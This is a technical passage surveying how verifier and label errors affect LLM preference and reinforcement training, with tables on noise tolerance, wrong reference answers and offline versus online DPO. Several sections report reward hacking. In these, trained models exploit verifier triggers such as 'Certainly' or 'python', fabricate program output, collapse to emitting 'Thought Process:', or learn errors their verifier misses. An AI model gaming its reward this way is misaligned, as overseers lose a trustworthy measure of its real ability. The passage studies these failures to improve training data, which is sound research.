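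The tools did not always help. On the mathematics pairs, judges with tools were right only about 56 per cent of the time, and the ArenaHard judge did better without them. These pairs use problems on which GPT-4o disagreed with the answer key, which makes wrong keys more common, so some of the low agreement may come from errors in the keys. On simple programming problems, where judges already scored above 97 per cent, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 failures outside the tools' intended subjects and found that the system had picked an unsuitable tool in 9. In 18, including some of those 9, the judge was wrong with or without tools. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and current judges would probably score higher, but a tool still helps only if it checks the point in dispute.

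A single accuracy figure can overstate how well any of these judges performs. *JudgeBoard* (2025) therefore reports accuracy on correct and wrong answers separately. One of its sets has 140 wrong answers and 19 correct ones, so a judge that always replied "wrong" would score 88 per cent.

### When two checks agree

Developers often accept a label if two models agree on it, but shared errors weaken this check. Suppose each of two judges accepts 100 of 1,000 wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both will accept about 10 of the same wrong answers. If half of each judge's errors are shared, both will accept at least 50.

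Models from the same family are especially likely to share errors, a risk that *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls a "family-level blind spot". Using models from different families does not fully solve the problem, as the panel of nine judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey showed.

*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges that failed in the same way. One geometry problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that is missing from the text. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and a judge marked this as wrong because the reference answer was 23. Neither judge recognised the problem with such unsuitable questions, and they agreed because both had been instructed to trust the reference.

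The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers to 4,181 cleaned problems, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Excluding cases with a fault in the dataset, the older judge, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4 per cent of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. But the judges may also have made errors on the other 3,843 answers, where they agreed. If 1 per cent of those verdicts were wrong, a review of the disagreements would miss about 38 errors. An audit therefore needs to check a random sample of the agreed labels as well.

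### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer causes more harm than an ordinary verifier error because it affects every answer to the question.

Among the 100 disagreements, Ballon and colleagues found 11 wrong or incomplete references. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The reference lists four pairs, but $(9, 2)$ also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution. Omni-Judge accepted it, but the more accurate judge rejected it because it was instructed to reject answers that differed from the reference.

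The error rate of 11 in 100 applies only to the disagreements, which are a selected group. At that rate, the 338 disagreements would include about 37 faulty references, or 0.9 per cent of all the problems in the dataset. Any faulty references that caused no disagreement would add to that total.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*). *KisMATH* (2025) reports a similar check of GSM8K using only OpenAI's o3. The table gives the percentage of questions with a wrong reference answer and the percentage with another fault, such as ambiguity or contradictory information.

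| Dataset | Source | Questions | Wrong reference | Other fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | *KisMATH* | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems) | Vendrow and colleagues | 174 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | Vendrow and colleagues | 270 | 0 | 0.7 |

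The two checks of GSM8K found rates of wrong reference answers that are consistent given the small samples, but their rates of other faults differ almost tenfold. Checking against more models flags more questions for inspection, and the reviewers may also have been stricter about wording. The introduction to the second study puts GSM8K's faults at 5 per cent, but the study's counts add up to 9 per cent. All these figures are lower bounds, because a question isn't inspected if every model gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

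Some reference answers contain small errors that a person can read past but that cause a program to grade incorrectly. *ASyMOB* (2025) identifies one in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The correct answer to the problem is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$, but the stored answer has a stray comma and reads "$\frac{1}{2}, \sqrt{x}$", so an exact checker rejects every correct response.

Developers can rarely read every question, so they use models to decide which to read. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes a check that flags questions on which several models choose the same answer but the key differs, and questions that more models miss than their overall accuracy would predict. If five models are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, all five should miss only about one question in 100,000. Real models tend to miss the same hard questions, so a flag is a reason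 to inspect the question, not proof that the key is wrong. The researchers reviewed every flagged question by hand.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a rule that takes less work for filtering NuminaMath, a large collection with many errors from scanned text. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each question up to eight times, and the researchers kept the question only if the majority answer matched the reference. They read questions that the model never solved and found that many were ambiguous or garbled. The rule also discards sound questions that are too hard for the model, and it keeps wrong reference answers that match the model's mistakes.

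### Duplicates, test questions and giveaways

Other faults appear only when the developer looks at the dataset as a whole. Duplicate questions give some problems extra weight, and they leak answers if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the evaluation set. Duplicates can also reveal errors in the reference answers, since at least one reference must be wrong if two copies have answers that aren't equivalent.

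Overlap between training data and public test sets makes later scores hard to interpret. *AceReason-Nemotron* removed training questions that shared a run of nine words or symbols with common mathematics benchmarks. This filter catches copies but not translations or reworded versions, and it can remove a harmless question that contains a stock phrase such as "what is the remainder when the number is divided by". Comparing questions by meaning finds more reworded copies, though someone still has to read the close matches.

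For preference pairs, the developer should also compare the chosen and rejected answers as two groups. If the chosen answer is longer in 70 per cent of pairs, the model can fit most of the labels by favouring longer answers. Average lengths can hide this pattern if chosen answers are longer in one subject and shorter in another. A more general test is to train a small classifier on superficial features only, such as length, number of headings and opening words. If it picks the chosen answer in much more than half of new pairs, the policy model can learn the same shortcut.

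Some giveaways are specific to how the data was made. *LeanPRM* removed incorrect proofs in which the faulty step stated its own error, and filtered out references to Lean. A model trained on the unfiltered proofs could have learned to spot these phrases instead of checking the mathematics.

### A verifier that worked on another task

A verifier that once produced good training data may not do so on new questions. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. A model wrote four answers to each question, and a Gemini model scored them without seeing the reference answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

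On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 65.4 to 75.0 per cent on the training questions and from 65.0 to 73.0 per cent on new ones. On MMMU, which covers 30 university subjects, Lin tried six combinations of model and verifier. Average accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on 200 new ones, so a developer who looked only at the training questions would have thought the verifier was working.

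An audit of the pairs would have given a warning. With the same 4-billion-parameter model and verifier, only 41 per cent of the chosen answers on MMMU were correct, and in 12 per cent of the pairs the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was correct. The verifier was only partly responsible for the wrong choices, because none of the four sampled answers was correct for 42 per cent of the questions.

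The proposed remedy, Asymmetric Acceptance Gating, keeps a pair only if the verifier gives the chosen answer a high score, at least 0.9 in most experiments. Many developers instead require a large gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose these scores are 0.55 and 0.02 in one pair, and 0.95 and 0.60 in another. The gap rule favours the first pair, although the verifier is barely confident in its chosen answer, while the gating rule keeps only the second. In a wider pool of MMMU pairs, 52 per cent of the chosen answers were correct before filtering. This rose to 87 per cent among the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest chosen scores, but fell to 47 per cent among the 40 per cent with the largest gaps.

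Lin also trained on pairs ordered by the true answers, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of wrong labels. The table gives accuracy on the 200 new questions, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

| Training pairs | Order of the answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.4 |
| All | Verifier's | 50.5 |
| All | True | 51.2 |
| Selected | Verifier's | 54.0 |
| Selected | True | 54.8 |

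Most of the benefit came from selecting which questions to keep rather than from correcting their labels. Selecting pairs added about 3.5 points with either ordering, while correcting the order on the same selected questions added 0.8. The high-confidence pairs probably came more often from questions for which the model had written a correct answer.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the title suggests. A fall of 1.4 points is about three questions out of 200. Gating beat the unfiltered pairs in all six combinations, but all six used the same test questions, so the results are not independent. The pattern was similar in a repeat on 300 new questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where scores fell 1.2 points without gating and rose 2.3 points with it.

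There is better evidence that training fails to carry over to new questions, and wrong labels explain only part of this failure. Across the six combinations, training on correctly ordered pairs raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 on new ones. In the pools used to compare filters, 52 per cent of the chosen answers were correct on both MathVista and MMMU, yet training helped on only one of them. A developer therefore needs a short trial run and a set of questions not used in training, as well as an audit of the labels.

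## How much label error training tolerates

After an audit estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong, the developer has to decide whether that is few enough for training. Models can often learn from data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong if the errors are random. A much smaller share can ruin a model if the wrongly accepted answers have a common feature that the model can learn to produce.

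### Randomly swapped pairs

Suppose every preference pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and labelling errors swap them with probability $p$. Let $d$ be the gradient of the DPO loss for a correctly labelled pair. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, so a swap reverses the gradient without changing its size. The expected gradient is

$$(1-p)\,d + p\,(-d) = (1-2p)\,d.$$

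With 10 per cent of the pairs swapped, the training signal at the start is still in the right direction on average, at 80 per cent of its normal strength. With 50 per cent swapped, the signal disappears, and above that the model learns to prefer wrong answers.

This result assumes that a swap is equally likely for every pair, whatever its length, subject or difficulty. It describes an average over many pairs, from which a small dataset can deviate by chance. It is also exact only at the start, because the weights change as the model learns. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the answer that is really correct, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - (1-p)$. A model that learns a general rule, and doesn't memorise individual pairs, therefore stops widening the margin at

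$$m^* = \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Random swaps limit how far training separates correct answers from wrong ones, but training still favors the correct answers if the swap rate $p$ is below one half. The table shows this limit for several swap rates. The last column shows how many times as many pairs the developer needs to keep the same ratio of signal to chance variation. This factor is $1/(1-2p)^2$, which is squared because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs.

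| Pairs swapped (%) | Strength of the initial signal | Largest margin | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 times |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.3 times |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25 times |

A verifier mislabels single answers, however, and most of the resulting faulty pairs contain two correct or two wrong answers. If the errors are random, such pairs contribute nothing about correctness on average, so the strength of the signal is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed ones. Let $a$ be the model's success rate on a question, $f$ and $g$ the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, and $q$ the share of answers it accepts. Then the difference is

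$$(1-f-g)\,\frac{a(1-a)}{q(1-q)}.$$

If 5 per cent of wrong answers are marked correct ($f = 0.05$) and 10 per cent of correct answers are marked wrong ($g = 0.10$), some pairs that rank an answer marked correct above one marked wrong will be reversed. The share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed pairs is 0.85 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.48 for one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Randomly swapping 7 per cent of correctly ordered pairs in the first case, and 26 per cent in the second, would weaken the signal by the same amount as these label errors. If the two error rates add up to less than 100 per cent, correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones at every level of difficulty.

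### Theory and tests of noisy preferences

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed how well a model ranks new pairs after a limited number of training steps on pairs, some of which had their labels swapped. Their theory covers DPO and related losses in a simplified task with two possible answers, each one token long. The prompts fall into two groups, each with its own correct answer, and the model's internal vectors for each group cluster around a different direction.

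If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer stays close to zero up to a swap rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. A large, clean-cut dataset can therefore tolerate swap rates close to 50 per cent. When the clusters are loose or close together, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2p)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

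Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, with swap rates from 0 to 50 per cent. The average vectors for the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart in the first set and 5.1 in the second. Accuracy stayed steady until higher swap rates in the first set, while in the second it soon began to fall almost in a straight line. The distance also depends on the model. In the second set, it was 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which tolerated swaps best, and 3.3 for a smaller Llama, which tolerated them worst.

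A developer can measure this distance before training. Two mathematics solutions that differ in one step probably have similar vectors, so results from statements that are easy to separate may overstate how much label error reasoning data tolerates. The theory is also about ranking two given answers, and a model that ranks solutions well doesn't necessarily write correct ones.

If the developer knows the swap rate, a modified loss can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of the swapped pairs:

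$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2p}.$$

Averaged over random swaps, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. At the start of training, the correction divides the ordinary gradient by $1-2p$, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. The chance variation grows by the same factor, so noisy data still requires extra pairs.

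*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair's label is right, swapped or a tie, rather than applying one error rate to the whole dataset. The tie option suits pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. Using Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of general questions, it did better than the competing methods at every rate tested, from 5 to 30 per cent of pairs swapped. This is a direct test of DPO with wrong labels, but it doesn't involve verified reasoning.

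### Random errors in online training

For reasoning and code, most of the experiments use online training. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 of the Python problems in MBPP, with 16 answers per problem. They inverted some of the test results, turning passes into failures and failures into passes, and drew new errors each time a problem came up. They then ran the true tests on the trained model's answers to 90 other problems. Their errors followed four patterns:

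- inverting the result of one test for one answer
- inverting all the results for one answer
- inverting the results of one test for every answer in the group
- inverting every result for every answer in the group.

The next table shows results for the last pattern, averaged over two fixed evaluations late in training and three to six runs per rate. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a penalty for answers without a code block. The score before training was 0.487.

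| Groups inverted (%) | Late score | Difference from clean training (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stays within one point at every tested error rate up to 20 per cent, but the interval at 20 per cent includes a loss of about three points. The intervals reflect only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger.

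Inverting a whole group preserves the average direction of training for the same reason as swapping a preference pair. GRPO gives each answer an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Inversion turns $r_i$ into $1-r_i$ and $\bar r$ into $1-\bar r$, while $s$ stays the same, so every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$. A swapped preference pair is an inverted group of two.

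The proportion isn't exact in real training because GRPO limits how much a single batch can change the model. The researchers also did not corrupt the penalty for missing code, so the model could learn to format its answers even at 50 per cent label error.

Errors in individual answers did more damage than errors across the whole group. Clean training reached a final score of 0.884. At a 10 per cent error rate, the score was 0.883 or 0.881 with the two patterns that affect the whole group, 0.863 when errors affected all the results for one answer, and 0.852 when they affected single results. Three of the four noisy scores come from only two runs each, but the gap has a plausible explanation. If all 16 answers fail every test, inverting the whole group makes them all pass, and every advantage is still zero. If the verifier wrongly passes one of them, that answer gets an advantage of about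 3.9 and the others get −0.26, so the model learns from a difference that doesn't exist.

Real verifiers usually err on individual answers, so their errors probably cause larger losses than the table shows. Plesner and colleagues also show that equal error rates can produce different signals. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are both 20 per cent. If one random event inverts every label in the group, the model gets the right comparison 80 per cent of the time and the reverse 20 per cent. If one event turns all passes into failures and an independent one turns all failures into passes, the model gets the right comparison 64 per cent of the time, the reverse 4 per cent, and no comparison 32 per cent. The average signal is the same in both cases.

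The researchers also replaced the real tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the verifier gave kept rising. Training had peaked at 0.817 even with 40 per cent of the groups inverted at random. The small verifier accepted more than 90 per cent of the correct results, so its weakness was accepting wrong ones. Each verifier was used in only one training run, but the results are consistent with the model learning to produce errors that its verifier misses.

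### Why earlier studies disagree

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier by Youden's index, $J = 1 - f - g$, the difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers it accepts. With equal error rates $p$, it is $1-2p$, and it also determines the sign of the signal in verified preference pairs. In their model of GRPO, the probability $w$ of a wrong answer changes according to

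$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(w)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is negative, they take over. Errors therefore affect the speed of learning and not its final result, as long as $J$ stays positive. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python tasks, accuracy rose or fell with the sign of $J$ as predicted.

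Slower training can still mean worse results in practice. The theory implies that with any false negatives, the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time, but with none it falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as long with false negatives and about three times as long without them. Gupta and Joshi list results from Rad and colleagues in which the score was 20.8 with clean rewards. At $J = 0.3$, it was 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, so false positives lowered the score more at equal $J$.

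Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and inverted the rewards for every answer to some of the questions. With 40 per cent of the questions inverted, the model's score on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.0, compared with 75.9 without errors. Training collapsed at 50 per cent. They argue that errors in the rewards for individual answers would only slow training, but Plesner and colleagues' results on code suggest that such errors are more harmful than errors that affect whole questions.

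Much of the rise from 5 per cent didn't require correct labels. When Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answers, the model still reached 70.2 per cent before its accuracy declined. Some models gain from random rewards, so a small loss under noise is weak evidence that the labels were good enough to teach mathematics. Tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which learned less from clean rewards too, collapsed when the rewards were inverted for 30 per cent of the questions, although $J$ was still positive at 0.4.

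In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found larger losses when false positives and false negatives occurred at different rates. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent. Cai and colleagues developed two corrections, both of which improved on uncorrected training. One removes the bias from the reward using estimates of both error rates. The other adjusts the training update using only the false negative rate, which a language model can estimate by rechecking rejected answers.

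*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) attributes the improvement to what is effectively a change in the learning rate. If so, Cai and colleagues' result agrees better with Rad and colleagues' theory than it first appears to, because a higher learning rate makes up for slower progress. But some of their noise depended on the format of the answer, whereas the theory assumes errors that depend only on correctness.

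Training settings explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also corrects for random errors, and Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points without the correction. In a short test, restoring the usual limit on each update recovered about 6 points, so the errors didn't cause the whole loss.

More computation doesn't always make up for label errors. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K with deliberately added reward errors stayed behind those trained on clean rewards, even with many more sampled answers per question. The theory's prediction is about longer training, so this result doesn't test it exactly, but a developer with a fixed budget faces the same loss in performance.

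Some supposedly wrong labels are right. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes earlier reports that training on entirely incorrect answers works almost as well as training on clean data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers built a set of wrong labels from a model's failed answers and found that 16.4 per cent of them were correct. Using the model's own wrong answers as references for every question lowered its MATH-500 score by 9 points.

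### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems such as $332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756$. They chose arithmetic because a program can check every answer exactly, so they could track the true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models online, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on new problems at each step. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a word or a format.

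The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 new problems after training with different verifiers. Before training, the two models scored 20.6 and 16.2 per cent.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
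| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

In these experiments, random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. When the verifier accepted approximate answers or the word "Certainly", accuracy rose but plateaued short of normal training, and when it accepted "python", training collapsed.

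Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The two trigger words had different effects because they occur in different kinds of answer. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then solved the problem as usual. Once nearly every answer contained it, all the answers in a group got the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from. With "python", the model wrote a short program and made up its output, giving −33.0534 instead of 79.637 for the example above.

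To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. They calculate each answer's advantage from its true correctness, $A^*(y)$, and average it over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one training run each. "To the result" appeared in 12.1 per cent of OLMo's initial answers and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. Accuracy levelled off at 68 per cent. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8 per cent, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat the prompt, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only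 5.9 per cent of answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

A verifier that accepted any answer containing "reason step by" would therefore have had a false positive rate of roughly 13 per cent at the start of training, and would have produced a useless model. But a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random produced a model that was right 87 per cent of the time.

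The same flaw can be harmless for another model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python", so training with that trigger went as well as clean training. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited the flaw.

The effects of systematic errors in ordinary verifiers vary just as much. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers with certain opening phrases. After a model was trained against it, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The tests accepted wrong programs, but the model apparently didn't learn to write these in place of correct ones.

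### A lower error rate and a worse model

In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues switched to a verifier that accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The original verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value in either direction. They halved this range, so that the new verifier accepted wrong answers only above the true value, or only below it.

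Suppose the true answer is 100 and a model's estimates are slightly uncertain. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model's answer is most likely to be accepted if it aims for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the model does better to aim for 105. The smaller range excludes more wrong answers but rewards consistent overestimation. The researchers also suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models towards over- or underestimation.

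The verifier's false positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent in both cases, so the starting rates did not describe most of the labels the models trained on. A developer who compared the two verifiers on a fixed sample of answers would have chosen the more harmful one.

### Prepared data

Most of these experiments used online training. With a fixed dataset, the model can't search for the verifier's flaws. A trigger that never appears in the sampled answers has no effect, and one that does appear stays equally common in the data throughout training.

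The model can still learn a trigger that already appears in its answers. Suppose it solves a question 20 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of its correct answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept anything. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 200 correct ones and 80 wrong ones. A verifier that accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers at random would accept the same numbers. But here, 100 of the 280 accepted answers contain the phrase and none of the rejected ones do, so the model can lower its DPO loss on 36 per cent of the pairs just by making the phrase more likely.

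Sampling new answers from the trained model restarts the search. If the model in this example learns to use the phrase as often as it appears in the accepted answers, and otherwise solves questions at the same rate, the phrase's share of the accepted answers rises from 36 per cent in the first round to 74 in the second and 93 in the third. The verifier's general accuracy can change too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. Each round of sampling therefore needs a new audit.

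With fixed data, a wrong label also stays wrong in all three epochs, and the model may memorise it. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new errors each time a problem came up, so mistakes about one problem could cancel out over time. At an error rate of 20 per cent, three independent labels for the same pair have a correct majority 90 per cent of the time. Training for a single epoch, as the Qwen team did, avoids repeating the errors.

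Large numbers of false negatives only delayed online training, but they can do more harm when the data is prepared in advance. If a verifier rejects every answer in English, an English dataset yields almost no accepted answers and therefore almost no pairs. The model can't adapt by switching to Chinese, because its answers are already fixed.

Wrong reference answers affect online and offline training similarly. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that in online training, a label affects the model only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. When data is prepared in advance, the sampling stage imposes the same condition, unless the developer uses the reference itself as the chosen answer.

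*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random and systematic errors in preference training. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on general preference data, swapping the labels of some pairs either at random or by length, to favour shorter answers. When they swapped 20 per cent or more of the pairs by length, models trained with Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, ranked test pairs less accurately than those trained with ordinary DPO. The accuracy of their own method, which limits the influence of pairs whose ranking is easily reversed, declined smoothly. A correction that assumes random errors can therefore perform worse than no correction when the errors follow a pattern.

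This experiment supports the distinction between random and systematic errors for offline data, but it measures ranking on general preferences, not the accuracy of new solutions. In the closest equivalent for reasoning, Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the reference answers with 0, but they did not compare the effect with that of random errors.

An error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a dataset is reliable. A 10 per cent error rate may do little harm if the errors are scattered, but a developer should not accept the same rate if most of the wrongly accepted answers share a format, a phrase or an unusual length. The developer can check the audited sample for features that are more common among the wrongly accepted answers than among the rest, then compare how often answers with and without each feature are correct. If answers with a feature are correct less often, the verifier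 is favouring a habit that makes the model worse, and the developer should fix the verifier or remove the affected answers before training.

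## What training results show about the data

Test scores after training on the prepared pairs show whether the model improved, but not why. A model can gain many points on a mathematics test by learning to put its answer in the expected box, by more often using a method it already knew, or by recalling test problems from pretraining. Each of these can happen even when the labels are wrong, so a gain is evidence that the labels are good only if the same training with worse labels produces a smaller gain.

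### The final scores of Qwen2.5

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives scores for the base models, which are pretrained only, and for the instruction-tuned models. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.8 to 75.5 per cent, and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose from 62.1 to 83.1. These gains combine the effects of fine-tuning, the offline stage and the online stage. The report gives no scores between the stages or for a model that skipped the offline stage.

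Comparing the model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage either. The finished Qwen2-7B scored 52.9 on MATH, 22.6 points below its successor, while the two base models were only 6.3 points apart. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from post-training, but the team had both expanded the fine-tuning data and added the offline stage.

The scores provide even less evidence about factuality. The team ran TruthfulQA on the base models, but its public tests of the finished models do not check the claims in long answers. The closest are multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU-redux, on which the 72-billion-parameter model's score rose from 83.9 to 86.8.

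The final scores show that the whole recipe produced a strong mathematics model and make it unlikely that the offline stage did serious lasting damage to that skill. They don't show how much the offline stage helped, because they would be much the same whether it had added ten points or none.

### Old samples and fresh samples

Lanchantin and colleagues varied only how often they refreshed the model that wrote the answers. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drew problems from the same pool of about 257,000 and checked answers with Math-Verify. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH-500, on 1,980 held-out problems from the training collection (NuminaMath) and on AMC23, a small set of competition problems.

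| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline training achieved about half the gain of online training. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates recovered the rest. Each stretch of 100 updates in effect trains on a small offline dataset, so the shortfall comes from using the same samples throughout rather than from preparing them in advance.

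Every run used the same checker and reference answers, so a worse verifier cannot explain the offline result. But fresh sampling does change how accurate the labels are and which problems the model trains on. As the model improves, a larger share of its accepted answers is correct, and problems it used to fail every time begin to yield pairs. In some configurations, the researchers also refreshed DPO's reference model, which allows more drift from the starting model.

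The reported uncertainties on MATH-500, 1.1 to 1.6 points, come from sampling 50 answers per problem from one trained model. They don't cover variation between training runs, so the differences among the last four rows mean little. The gap of about five points between offline and online training is more convincing because there is a gap on all three tests. A similar gap appeared in training on chat requests with a reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0 to 39.4 per cent with offline DPO and to 62.8 per cent with online DPO. All of these runs started from the same model.

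A disappointing result from offline training may come from stale samples rather than bad labels. Sampling new answers from the trained model, checking them with the same verifier and training again can help separate the two causes. If the second round brings a large gain, stale samples probably limited the first round.

Lanchantin and colleagues also found that later training can erase an earlier gain. Their model reached 58.7 per cent on MATH-500 after online training on mathematics, then fell to 33.3 after further training on chat requests, well below its starting score. Training on both kinds of data together gave 57.3. Qwen2.5 was trained in a similar order, first on verified pairs and then with a reward model. Its mathematics scores stayed high, so it had no drop that large, but a smaller loss would not show in the final scores.

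### Gains from random and wrong rewards

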